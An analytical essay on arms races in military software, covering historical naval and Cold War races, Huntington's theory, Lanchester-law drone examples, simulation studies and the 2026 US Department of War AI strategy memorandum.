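# Arms races in military software: hidden upgrades, worst-case planning and the prospects for agreed limits

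## Counting weapons and comparing software

An arms race is a peacetime contest in which two states, or two alliances, build up their forces in response to each other, each setting its level of armament by its rival's. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington used this reaction to decide which buildups counted as races. He excluded the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it apparently happened without regard to any other fleet. A government may also buy weapons to help an industry or reduce unemployment rather than to match a rival.

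In a quantitative arms race, rivals add more of the same kinds of weapons or troops, as France and Germany did with their armies between 1871 and 1914. After France reorganised its army in 1889 and made a much larger share of young men liable to serve, Germany added 20,000 soldiers the next year and more three years after that. In a qualitative arms race, rivals replace their weapons or improve what they can do. In 1850 France launched the Napoléon, a steam warship with 92 guns that outclassed anything in the British fleet until Britain launched a ship to match it two years later. By 1858, on Huntington's figures, Britain had 64 ships of the line (the largest warships of the day) and France had 39. Those totals included 35 older sailing ships for Britain and 10 for France, so a count of only the steam-driven ships would have shown the two navies equal, with 29 each.

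Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to build up in response to what the other has, or may have. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Both terms come from nuclear strategy, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses them as its baseline definition of "strategic stability". The nuclear policy analyst James Acton, in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), argues that they are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear attack can fire its weapons within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Acton ties these responses to the fear of nuclear first use, but a state can also build up drones or air defences because it fears losing a conventional war. The order of the timescales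 is also less certain than it was in 2013, because a state that can improve old weapons with new code may be able to do so faster than it can move them.

### What a Cold War planner learned from a count

During the Cold War, analysts usually compared the two alliances in Europe by counting their tanks, guns, aircraft and troops. Planners could use a count to judge how large an attack the other side could mount, and a series of counts to judge how fast its forces were growing. Tanks are also slow to build and hard to hide in large numbers, so a count was still roughly right a year later.

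Officials on both sides knew that the totals could mislead. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitrii Yazov, told colleagues in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that they had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO. But he added that NATO's tanks were better and the United States had more aircraft, so the two alliances were roughly evenly matched. (The Center for History and New Media has published an extract from the meeting summary.) That January, a US Senate report had found "a rough and uneasy balance" and warned that "bean counts" of weapons could make the West look hopelessly outmatched and open it to blackmail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The counts themselves were also disputed. NATO's own estimates, published later that year, clashed with those of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, as the Los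 Angeles Times noted in *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

Analysts tried to account for the quality of weapons as well as their number. Lussier (1988) used a scoring method to do this in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. In rough outline, the method multiplies the number of weapons of each type in a division by an index of that type's effectiveness and by a weight for how much that class of weapon matters in ground combat. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the score of one American armoured division. Dividing the sum for all Warsaw Pact forces by the sum for all NATO forces gives a single ratio.

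That ratio depended heavily on who mobilised and when. With prompt NATO mobilisation and no Polish or Czechoslovak troops on the other side, it never passed 1.3 in the first 90 days. With a week's delay and France staying out, it started above 3.7. Most experts at the time put the highest ratio NATO could withstand across the whole front between 1.2 and 2.0, so the same weapons, scored the same way, could look adequate or hopeless depending on these assumptions.

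Still, the scores let planners compare quality and quantity on a single scale. Lussier estimated that re-equipping American units with the most modern tanks, fighting vehicles and helicopters would lower the ratio by 2 percent, and that adding one more division, at roughly the same cost, would lower it by the same amount.

Lussier warned that the method could not quantify training, morale or leadership, and that it ignored support equipment and tactical aircraft, two areas in which NATO was thought strong. Around the same time, experts advising the GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, also considered readiness, mobilisation, sustainability and logistics, none of which a tank count captures. Nuclear planners had a similar problem, because the number of missiles in a rival's silos does not show how close the warheads would land or how many missiles would work. Mathematical models of a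 nuclear exchange did include accuracy. Acton suggests that analysts concentrated on such technical traits partly because they could quantify them, and neglected panic, bad advice and misperception because they could not.

So counting was always crude, but most of what it missed changed slowly. An army takes longer than a fortnight to become well trained, and a mediocre tank was still mediocre three months later. An analyst could therefore assign a weapon its index and leave it unchanged for some years.

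### One airframe, several weapons

Software puts that assumption in doubt. A software-defined capability is one whose performance depends mainly on code, models and data, so that it can change while the hardware stays the same. The phrase came to military affairs from commercial computing, where engineers run data centres as pools of cheap, interchangeable machines under central software. In *Software-Defined Warfare*, Mulchandani and Shanahan (2022) urged the Pentagon to treat drones, ships and aircraft in much the same way, keeping the machines simple and replaceable and putting the complexity into code that engineers can revise at any time. In *Software-defined Defence*, an IISS study, Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) made this a general principle for designing armed forces. A military that follows it separates sensors from weapons, software from hardware, and data from the programs that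 use them, and links them all in networks it can rearrange.

Suppose that two small attack drones have the same wings, motor, camera, radio and processor, but different software. The first navigates by satellite signals, so it loses its way when an enemy jams them. The second also compares what its camera sees with a stored map, so it can keep navigating. Each carries a target-recognition model, a program that labels objects in the camera image as, say, a truck or a tank. Its accuracy depends on its training data, the example images from which it learned. Mulchandani and Shanahan point out that images of Eastern Europe's snowy or muddy fields differ greatly from images of the South China Sea's open water and scattered islands. A model trained on one region may do badly in the other. Each drone also has a jamming library, a store of known enemy radio and radar signals with a response to each.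 If the enemy switches to a signal that is not in the library, the drone may have no response to it.

Two drones that look identical in a photograph can run different software, and in a fight one might find its target while the other crashes. Software can also change what a drone is for. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert note in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that a single drone can go from reconnaissance to electronic attack by loading different software.

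There are limits to what new code can do, and they fall in different places for different parts of the drone.

| Part | What an update can change | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation code | How the drone combines satellite, camera and motion readings; its stored maps | A camera, motion sensor or antenna that it lacks |
| Target-recognition model | Which objects it can label, and how often it errs | A faster processor for a much larger model; a thermal camera for work at night |
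| Training data | Nothing directly: engineers retrain the model on new images, then install it by update | Sensors to gather the images, if existing ones cannot |
| Jamming library | The list of known signals and the response to each | A radio that covers new frequencies, or more transmitting power |
| Airframe and motor | Little, beyond how the autopilot handles them | Longer range, heavier payload, higher top speed |

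Where a software update is enough, Soare and colleagues estimate that it can add or improve a function in weeks or months, while a comparable gain from hardware takes about a decade. Mid-life upgrades to major equipment usually come 12 to 16 years after it enters service. In electronic warfare, new software can already be released daily, and often hourly if conditions demand it.

These are the favourable cases. The same study found that most advanced defence software sits inside custom-built hardware, which engineers have to modify before they can add a new function. The American F-22 and F-35 fighters cannot share information with each other because their data links are incompatible, and the US Air Force eventually dropped the F-22 from a programme meant to connect its forces. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025), in *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, reported that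 the Pentagon still had no department-wide process for updating software fast enough to keep pace with threats. Lord and Patt, in *Compiling Advantage*, argue that software is not inherently adaptable and that armed forces are often stuck with outdated code. Testing should also slow updates, but Schmidt and colleagues warn that the Pentagon can now field new software faster than it can check that the change works and has broken nothing else. The update cycle, the time from noticing a problem or an enemy countermeasure to fielding the fix, therefore varies enormously between forces and between weapons, and it may be much shorter in war than in peace.

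### Hidden, fast and hard to compare

A rival's planners face three difficulties with software. They can hardly observe an upgrade, the capability may change quickly, and they have no good way to compare the two sides' inventories. Each difficulty can occur without the others, but they are easy to treat as a single problem because a drone with new recognition code may present all three at once.

Concealment is much older than software. In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building more battleships than it had announced, and built four extra ones as a precaution. The suspicion proved groundless. Battleships took years to build and the two navies had ships of the same kind, so the scare was not caused by rapid change or by difficulty in comparing weapons. Concealment is also seldom total. Huntington thought an arms race required some knowledge of a rival's forces,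 since a government cannot react to something it has never heard of. Patchy knowledge is enough. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. With software, even the owner may be unsure how good a system is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which users first overestimate a new system and later, as it improves, trust it less than it deserves.

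Capability can also change quickly in plain view. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. This quickly changed the readiness of a force whose aircraft anyone could count. Software upgrades can be public too. In 2024, the US Navy installed an update to its Aegis combat system, which controls a warship's sensors and weapons, while ships were at sea. Because the update is public knowledge, rivals know that those ships improved, though not by how much.

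Huntington distinguished similar forces, such as two fleets of battleships, from complementary ones, such as one side's submarines and the other's submarine-hunting destroyers. A count is usually enough to compare battleships, but comparing submarines with destroyers also requires a judgment about how many destroyers offset one submarine, even if both sides publish full lists and build nothing new for ten years. Software extends this problem to forces that look similar, because two outwardly identical drones may no longer be equally capable.

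Solving one of these difficulties may not help with the others. Concealment encourages worst-case planning, in which a state sizes its forces against the strongest capability a rival might have rather than the most likely one. Inspectors with full access to the code could in principle end this, but their findings would soon be out of date if the code changed every two weeks. Slower updates would keep the findings current for longer, but negotiators would still lack a common unit for defining parity, or equality of strength. For example, there is no accepted way to determine whether fifty more drones would offset a better recognition model.

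### Four answers

The question is whether capabilities that are hidden, fast-changing and hard to compare make arms competition less stable, by pushing states to plan for the worst and by making agreements on restraint or parity hard to sustain. One answer is that hidden upgrades are destabilising, because a government that cannot see its rival's code will arm against the best code the rival might have. Another, which draws on Huntington, is that races in quality tend to settle into rough parity, so the danger is smaller than it looks. Others start from Mulchandani and Shanahan's expectation that the side that adapts faster will have the advantage, and conclude that speed can preserve a lead that a state would lose by accepting limits. A fourth answer is that agreed limits are still possible if they apply to what outsiders can see, such as launchers, airframes and bases, rather than the code.

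## The case that hidden upgrades drive worst-case planning

Pessimists argue that a state cannot see its rival's software, so it has to allow for a wide range of possible capability. In their view, its planners size their forces to the top of that range because having too few weapons could lose a war, while having too many only wastes money. The rival sees the extra weapons but does not know how good they are, so it does the same.

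Few writers defend every step of this argument. Most defend one or two, and some of them are writing about nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, where a mistake would do far more harm than in a contest between drones.

### Who holds which link

The least controversial claim is that outsiders cannot see software. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and one that chooses its own targets can be a single checkbox on an operator's screen. Help Net Security writes in *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, expects states to rely more on assumptions about each other as verification becomes harder.

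Secrecy about existing weapons means planners have to consider a wider range of possible capabilities. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) looked at loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about how well these weapons recognise targets and whether anyone has used them in combat without human supervision. The specifications of at least 14 models suggest they could follow or attack an individual on their own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to disclose their broad capabilities and deployments, partly because they fear that secrecy will let the major powers drift into an arms race.

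*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The paper is about a contest between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people. The measurement problem also applies to a drone's recognition model, though the possible gap between the two sides is much smaller.

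The classic statement about the consequences of error comes from Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the 1960s. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. For the United States, that meant being able to absorb an all-out surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. McNamara did not believe the Soviets were trying to acquire the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he thought the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep the necessary forces whatever the answer. It had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, though he estimated that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

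A nuclear planner has good reason to plan for the worst plausible case, since a shortfall could mean the end of the country. A state might recover from a shortage of drones on one part of its border. Factories and test flights also put some limit on how many missiles a rival could plausibly have, but it is hard to say how good its code could plausibly be.

Altmann and Sauer are the main source for the last link, the rival's response. They expect autonomous weapons to start an arms race because they promise a large advantage in speed and are easy to copy. Many of the parts are commercial products. The laser sensors in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The rest is mostly software, which engineers can copy without effort and hackers can steal. Altmann and Sauer also quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in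 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

In Altmann and Sauer's account, the main driver of the race is easy copying. Uncertainty intensifies the race, because each side speculates about the other's progress, but does not start it. They mention worst-case thinking only in connection with Russia and NATO. There they worry that swarms of small drones might threaten nuclear forces, and that this possibility would make both sides nervous even if neither had much confidence in such an attack.

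They therefore support the pessimists' case less than they first appear to. Greater openness would do little to stop an arms race driven by copying, since a state that knew exactly what its rival's drones could do would have just as much reason to copy them. Easy copying also means that a secret lead may not last. If hidden upgrades cause arms races in their own right, it must be because of how planners respond to not knowing what their rivals can do.

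### A worked example with drones

Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how large that response could be. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it during the First World War as a simple model of a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Suppose that Blue has B units, Red has R units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate, b for Blue's and r for Red's. Blue then loses units at the rate rR and Red loses them at the rate bB. It follows that the quantity bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the fight, so Blue wins if bB² is larger at the start and Red wins if rR² is. In words:

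fighting strength = effectiveness per unit × (number of units)²

Numbers count twice because a side that doubles its force doubles its firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Studies comparing the law with real battles have had mixed results. The law also fits attack drones imperfectly, since a drone that blows itself up on its first target cannot keep shooting, but it is enough to show the mechanism.

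Red has 100 drones. Blue can count them but does not know how effective they are. Each might be only as effective as one of Blue's, or up to four times as effective.

| Effectiveness of each Red drone, relative to Blue's | Drones Blue needs to match Red's 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the low case) | 100 |
| 2 | 141 |
| 2.5 (the middle of the range) | 158 |
| 4 (the worst case) | 200 |

If Blue plans for the worst case, it builds 200. Red now counts 200 Blue drones and does not know how good they are either. If Red also allows for a fourfold disadvantage, it needs 400. Blue then needs 800, and Red 1,600. Each side multiplies the other's total by the square root of the largest disadvantage in its range. If the range stopped at 1.2 instead of 4, each step would add only about 10 percent.

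Each side's worst case is that the other's drones are four times as good as its own, and these cannot both be true. If the drones are equal, a Red force of 400 has four times the strength of a Blue force of 200, although Red only meant to keep level.

The second row of the table also shows the effect of a hidden update. Suppose the two sides start with 100 equal drones each, and Red installs software that doubles the effectiveness of its own. Red's strength doubles, though an observer would still count 100 drones. Red would have needed 41 percent more drones to gain as much from numbers alone, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

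The square law makes quality look less important than some other rules would. If strength were effectiveness times the number of drones, Blue would need 400 drones for the worst case, Red would reply with 1,600, and an update that doubled effectiveness would have the same effect as adding 100 percent more drones.

### How the spiral weakens

The example assumes that Blue cares only about having too few drones. Suppose instead that it also cares about waste, and thinks every effectiveness value between 1 and 4 is equally likely. A shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order faces the same problem, which has a standard solution. If Blue considers each missing drone nine times as bad as each surplus one, it should build enough to be safe in 90 percent of cases, which means planning for an effectiveness of 3.7 and building 192 drones. If it considers them equally bad, it should plan for the middle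 of the range and build 158.

That is still a large increase, but only because the range assumes Red's drones are at least as good as Blue's. If Blue thought they were as likely to be worse as better, and minded building too many as much as building too few, it would build 100 and the race would never start. The pessimists' case therefore assumes that planners tend to overestimate their rival, or that they fear building too few much more than building too many. One or both are probably true of many planners, but neither follows from the fact that software is hard to see.

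The example also has no budget limit, although five rounds of building take the larger force to 3,200 drones and cost would at some point become an obstacle. States may also stop because they feel safe. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two equal states that decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms, and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. This happens at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). When *m* is 1.5, they stop at three units each, since a fourth would give an advantage of only 4 to 3. When *m* is 1.1 they stop at 11, and when it is 1 they never stop. The stopping point is also higher if a state can build more before its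 rival reacts, which secrecy can make possible.

Software undermines this reason for stopping. Large forces are safer in Fearon's model because one extra unit matters less when each side already has 30 than when each has three. But a software update can improve every drone at once. If strength is effectiveness times number, an update that doubles effectiveness gives one side a 2-to-1 advantage whether each side has three drones or 30. When *m* is 1.5, no equal number of drones would keep both states safe from such an update, though any equal number would when *m* is 3.

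This partly supports the pessimists' case, because an unseen update could leave states insecure at every level of armament. But it also weakens the case, because stockpiling drones is a poor remedy if the rival will match them, and a state that understood this would do better to spend the money on making attacks harder.

The argument also assumes that states respond to an upgrade by building more weapons. If Red doubles the effectiveness of its drones with a software update and Blue does the same, the balance returns to where it was without either side building more drones. Red may not notice Blue's update, and so would have no reason to respond. The competition then continues in software, which could still be tense and expensive, but the two sides stop doubling the number of drones they have.

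Blue could also vary its defences. Altmann and Sauer list microwaves, lasers, radio jammers, nets and trained hunting birds among the possible countermeasures to small drones. Software that helps a drone navigate despite jamming doesn't help it get through a net. Suppose that half of Blue's sites rely on jammers and half on nets, and that Red's secret update makes its drones four times as effective against jammers but no better against nets. Averaged over all the sites, they are 2.5 times as effective, and Blue needs 158 drones instead of 200. This is optimistic if Red can find out which sites have only jammers and attack those. Even so, a mixed defence lowers the top of the range without Blue needing to know anything about Red's code.

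### A reassuring estimate expires

Even if a spy correctly reported that the two sides' drones are equally good today, Blue would not know how good Red's will be in a year, when the drones Blue orders now arrive. If Red can release an update every month, and each might improve its drones by 10 percent, they could be about 3.1 times as effective by then. To be sure of matching them, Blue would have to order enough drones to bring its force up to 177.

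The limits of the drone's sensors and processor would probably prevent twelve such gains in a row. But fast change still adds to the fear of hidden strength, because even a correct estimate may be out of date before the response to it is ready. The danger depends on how quickly the rival can improve compared with how quickly a state can respond, so a state that can update its own drones within weeks has much less need to buy extra ones in advance.

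Rendall and colleagues expect that AI which helps to build better AI could give one state a decisive lead very quickly. They note that scholars since Thucydides have treated shifts in power as a cause of war. On this view, a state that expects its rival to overtake it may start a war rather than just build more weapons.

Uncertainty does not always make governments pessimistic, however. Rendall and colleagues also warn that two states might go to war because each overestimated its own chances. Such overconfidence is the opposite of worst-case planning, and it gives a state less reason to build up beforehand. Michael Horowitz, discussing nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that pessimists make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will work out. Horowitz suggests that the risks of AI could equally make leaders more careful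 about where they use it. A government that does not trust its own drone software might be similarly careful, though it could just as easily respond by buying more drones.

### What happens in simulated races

Simulations let researchers run this kind of reaction thousands of times under different conditions. Wilmes (2023) built one for *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a master's thesis supervised partly at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) reports results from the same model, so the two works are one piece of evidence.

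The model has two fictional countries. The hegemon is richer and starts with more and better autonomous weapons, but the rising power's smaller economy grows faster. Each country estimates the other's autonomous forces, decides what margin of superiority it wants, and orders more weapons if it falls short of that margin. The weapons arrive after a delay, and their quality depends on progress in AI and on access to skilled researchers and components such as semiconductors. Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times, each time simulating 30 years with a different combination of budgets, delays and other conditions. They counted a run as an arms race if either country's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent within five years.

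About 40 percent of the runs met that test. The abstract says most runs led to races, which does not match the results. Both countries increased their spending that sharply in roughly four-fifths of the races. The hegemon came out ahead in only 26 percent of the races, compared with 50 percent of the runs without a race.

Some of the details fit the pessimists' account well. Races were more likely when the countries reacted quickly to each other, and a larger error in estimating the other side's forces strengthened the urge to build. The hegemon did not much mind how many weapons its rival had, as long as it believed that its own were better. Once it lost that belief, it began to accumulate weapons, whether or not its own were still superior. Doubts about quality led to a race in quantity, as in the Lanchester example.

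Wilmes and van Waas also tried a limit on autonomy, under which a machine could propose an action but needed human approval to carry it out. The share of runs with races fell from 40 to 29 percent, but the countries competed in numbers instead, and the hegemon won only 12 percent of the remaining races. Sabotaging the rival prevented more races. When the hegemon obstructed the rising power's access to money, components and researchers, races occurred in 10 percent of runs, and when each country obstructed the other, there were none. The model left out the costs of sabotage, such as lost trade, and the chance that it would fail.

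The 40 percent figure is the share of sampled combinations that led to an arms race, not an estimate of how likely a real one is. The researchers chose which combinations to sample and estimated many of the inputs themselves, including the delays and the number of operators each weapon needs. A different threshold for what counts as a race would also have changed the figure. In the model, countries could not negotiate, form alliances or go to war, and technology improved at the same pace whatever they did.

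Wilmes and van Waas's model cannot show whether states react to hidden upgrades, because the reaction is built in. Each country wants a margin of superiority from the start, and the runs differ only in how large and how urgent the response is. The countries also don't plan for the worst. They overestimate or underestimate each other by about 25 percent, far less than the fourfold range in the drone example. Wilmes and van Waas measured strength as the number of weapons times their average effectiveness. Under the square law, numbers would count for more, and some of the winners might change.

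According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the present competition in military AI is not an arms race, because spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races. He sees it as more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The pessimists could accept that description, since it is close to the mechanism they propose, but the slow growth in spending suggests that the effect has so far been modest. However, spending is an imperfect measure of competition in software, because an update that gives 100 drones the strength of 141 might cost very little.

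## Two cases for competing without limits

Huntington would have expected slow growth in spending from a race in quality. In 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing long-range missiles, he argued that such a race might be "a most desirable form of competition" between them. He thought it would cost less than a race in numbers and that neither side would stay ahead for long. The US government and some American analysts, by contrast, now accept an open race in military AI because they think the United States can stay ahead.

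### A series of short races

Huntington argued that in a race in numbers, the state with more money and determination eventually pulls ahead, and the other rarely catches up. A state that is about to fall behind for good may decide to fight while it still can. He compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line, because each new weapon reduces the value of a lead in the old ones. The faster new weapons arrive, the less time either side has to build a lead in any of them, and the closer the two stay to equality. He thought equality made war less likely.

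The rivalry between Britain and France is his fullest example. After the French drew level in steam-driven ships of the line in 1858, Britain outbuilt them, and by 1861 it had 53 afloat to France's 35. But the French had already moved on to ironclads, warships protected by iron armour, and launched their first in November 1859, 13 months before the British. In February 1863 each navy had four ironclads ready for action, though France's carried 146 guns and Britain's 116. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with 19 to 13. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* dates the recovery earlier, and reports that Britain had twice as many ironclads in commission as France by 1864.

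Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, with so many heavy guns that it made every earlier battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain had 63 of the older battleships and Germany 26, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorised 12 ships of the new type and Germany nine, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Admiral John Fisher had pushed for the design anyway, because other navies were about to build something similar. Huntington thought Fisher was right, because Germany's strength in the new ships never exceeded 64 percent of Britain's.

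These cases support only part of the theory. A new type of ship did wipe out much of the old lead, but both times Britain, which had more money and more shipyards, won the next race within a few years. Huntington answered that new designs came too slowly. If Germany had introduced a still better battleship in 1909, he argued, Britain would have had to start again before it had secured its lead in Dreadnoughts. So equality depends on the next innovation arriving before the richer state has finished building the last one, a condition that software seems to meet easily.

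His most recent evidence came from nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. The second gap depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 had a different design from the American one and yielded about 400 kilotons, while the American device yielded more than 10 megatons. Soviet scientists first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, three years after the United States.

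### Budgets and public opinion

Huntington also argued that a race in quality mostly redirects military spending, because states stop buying old weapons when they start buying new ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, in the five years to 1908–09, as the first Dreadnoughts entered the fleet. American military budgets dropped at first when the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1956. Huntington thought costs rise sharply only if a state tries to keep the old weapons as well.

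Two of these periods make the argument look stronger than it is. The Korean War ended in 1953, so American budgets would probably have fallen anyway. The Dreadnought figures stop just before the scare of 1909, when Britain ordered its four extra battleships. But the argument applies quite well to software, because new code replaces old code on the same drone, so nobody has to pay for two drones.

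Huntington also saw a political advantage in races in quality. A long race in numbers needs more and more taxes and conscripts, so governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice. Eventually the public wants the race to end, by war if negotiation fails. A race in quality mainly involves scientists, officials and specialised firms, and can continue without much public attention.

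When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor classified the 12 finished races on Huntington's list. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six that were at least partly qualitative. This is weaker support than it appears, because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so they are hardly independent. The editor also classed the Anglo-German naval race as one that petered out, although the two countries were at war two years after it slackened.

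Later researchers disagreed about whether arms races lead to war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted tests that could show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and less reliance on military spending data. If Huntington was right about budgets, a study that identifies races by rising spending will miss many of the qualitative ones. The strategist Colin Gray, in a 1982 essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021), raised the possibility that arms races were largely an invention of polemicists and of social scientists looking for a general theory.

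There is also a tension within Huntington's theory. He thought war was most likely at the start of an arms race, before the rivals had got used to each other's efforts, but he also wrote that when innovation is rapid, races are "always beginning, never ending". Together, these claims suggest that a fast race in quality would be dangerous all the time. He could reply that the early danger comes from a political challenge, such as a weaker state's demand for equality, and that a new weapon does not reopen that dispute. This reply is fair for a battleship that everyone expected, but less convincing for an upgrade that suddenly persuades one side it could win.

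### How the theory fared in the Cold War

A US Army colonel at the National War College later tested the theory on the superpowers. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, called a race quantitative if one side's arms grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years and the other side's did the same after a suitable delay. He called it qualitative if new kinds of weapon made the old ones obsolete about every five years. By these standards, the superpowers had an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. Their long-range nuclear forces also went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, slightly more than one every five years.

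As the race shifted towards quality, the two sides reached rough nuclear parity and Americans became less afraid of war. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings gave Huntington only "qualified support", though, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to be cautious. They needed troops on the Chinese border, and each superpower could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. He also noted that the French political thinker Raymond Aron disagreed with Huntington and saw the race in quality as the main threat to coexistence.

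Jennings's data also conflict with Huntington's prediction that the American lead in quality would disappear. The United States kept that lead throughout the period, while the Soviet Union went on adding missiles until it had more bombers and long-range missiles in total. So the two sides became roughly equal largely because Soviet numbers made up for American quality.

Steady software updates may also not be the kind of race that either Jennings or Huntington had in mind. Jennings deliberately excluded gradual improvements, and Huntington was writing about new weapons that replaced old ones. A drone model that gets slightly better every month does not make both sides start again as equals. The state that is ahead keeps its data, its engineers and most of its code, and may improve faster because of them.

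### When a weapon takes no time to build

Huntington expected rivals to stay level in quality for two reasons. First, separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to find the same answer at about the same time. Second, a new weapon took years to get from design to large-scale use, so news of it would leak and the rival could start its own programme before the leader had enough of them to matter. In the autumn of 1860, for example, France began a programme of ten more ironclads. The British learned of it the following February and responded with nine of their own.

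Software threatens the second reason most. Suppose two navies each need two years to build the first ship of a new type, and can then launch five a year. If the second navy starts six months late because it took that long to learn of the first navy's plans, it will never be more than three ships behind. Now suppose the new weapon is code, which one side installs on 1,000 drones overnight. If the rival again takes six months to find out, it faces 1,000 improved drones for all that time and has none of its own. The delay is the same, but the state with the new code can use its whole upgraded force while the lead lasts.

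Fast production also helps the follower, which can update 1,000 drones overnight once it has matching code. The length of the lead therefore depends on how quickly the follower notices the upgrade and writes that code. If a captured drone lets its engineers do both within a week, the lead lasts about a week.

In peacetime there may be no drone to capture. A half-built battleship was hard to hide, but new code can sit unused on a server until the first day of a war. That would be the worst situation for Huntington's theory, because the rival would learn of the upgrade only when it was under attack. But the state that saved the upgrade would never have tried it against the real enemy, so it could not be sure that the upgrade worked.

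His first reason is more convincing. Before the First World War, as Huntington noted, private arms firms sold to any government that would pay, so the major powers ended up with similar weapons. Commercial AI may have the same effect, because rivals can copy much of it, as Altmann and Sauer expected. Data from a rival's operations is harder to copy.

Even a very short lead can do damage. In March 1862 the Confederate ironclad Merrimac destroyed two wooden Union warships in an afternoon. A Union ironclad arrived that night and fought it to a draw the next day. Huntington rightly used the Merrimac to show how briefly an innovation gives an advantage, but the Union still lost two ships. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, made a similar objection in the 1987 reprint, warning that the Soviet Union might pull ahead for a while and that its leaders might not wait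 for the West to catch up.

### The American case for speed

American policy on military AI now rests on the hope that speed can preserve a lead. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The department issued three memoranda that day, including this one, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

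In the memorandum the secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". Officials are to measure cycle time, which is much the same as the update cycle, and treat it as a decisive variable. They must arrange with AI companies to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and make this a primary criterion when buying models in future. A project called Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A new board will meet monthly to waive requirements not set by legislation, and Hegseth wants to remove obstacles to rapid fielding in testing, certification and contracting.

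Hegseth also tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. If he meant this, he was prepared to field some systems that might not work as intended. A reasonable argument for doing so is that a state that waits for a flawless system may have to fight with an old one. But fast updates spread mistakes quickly. If a new recognition model has a fault, so will every drone that installs it, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it against all of them.

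The 30-day target may give American forces less of a lead than it seems to. A publicly available model is often available to a rival too, or at least to its engineers working through a foreign company. American forces would then gain an advantage only by connecting the model to their own weapons and data sooner. Hegseth claims such an advantage in two decades of operational data, which he thinks no other military can replicate. The target also makes American forces slightly easier to assess, because anyone can look up which models came out last month, though an outsider would still not know what the armed forces had connected them to.

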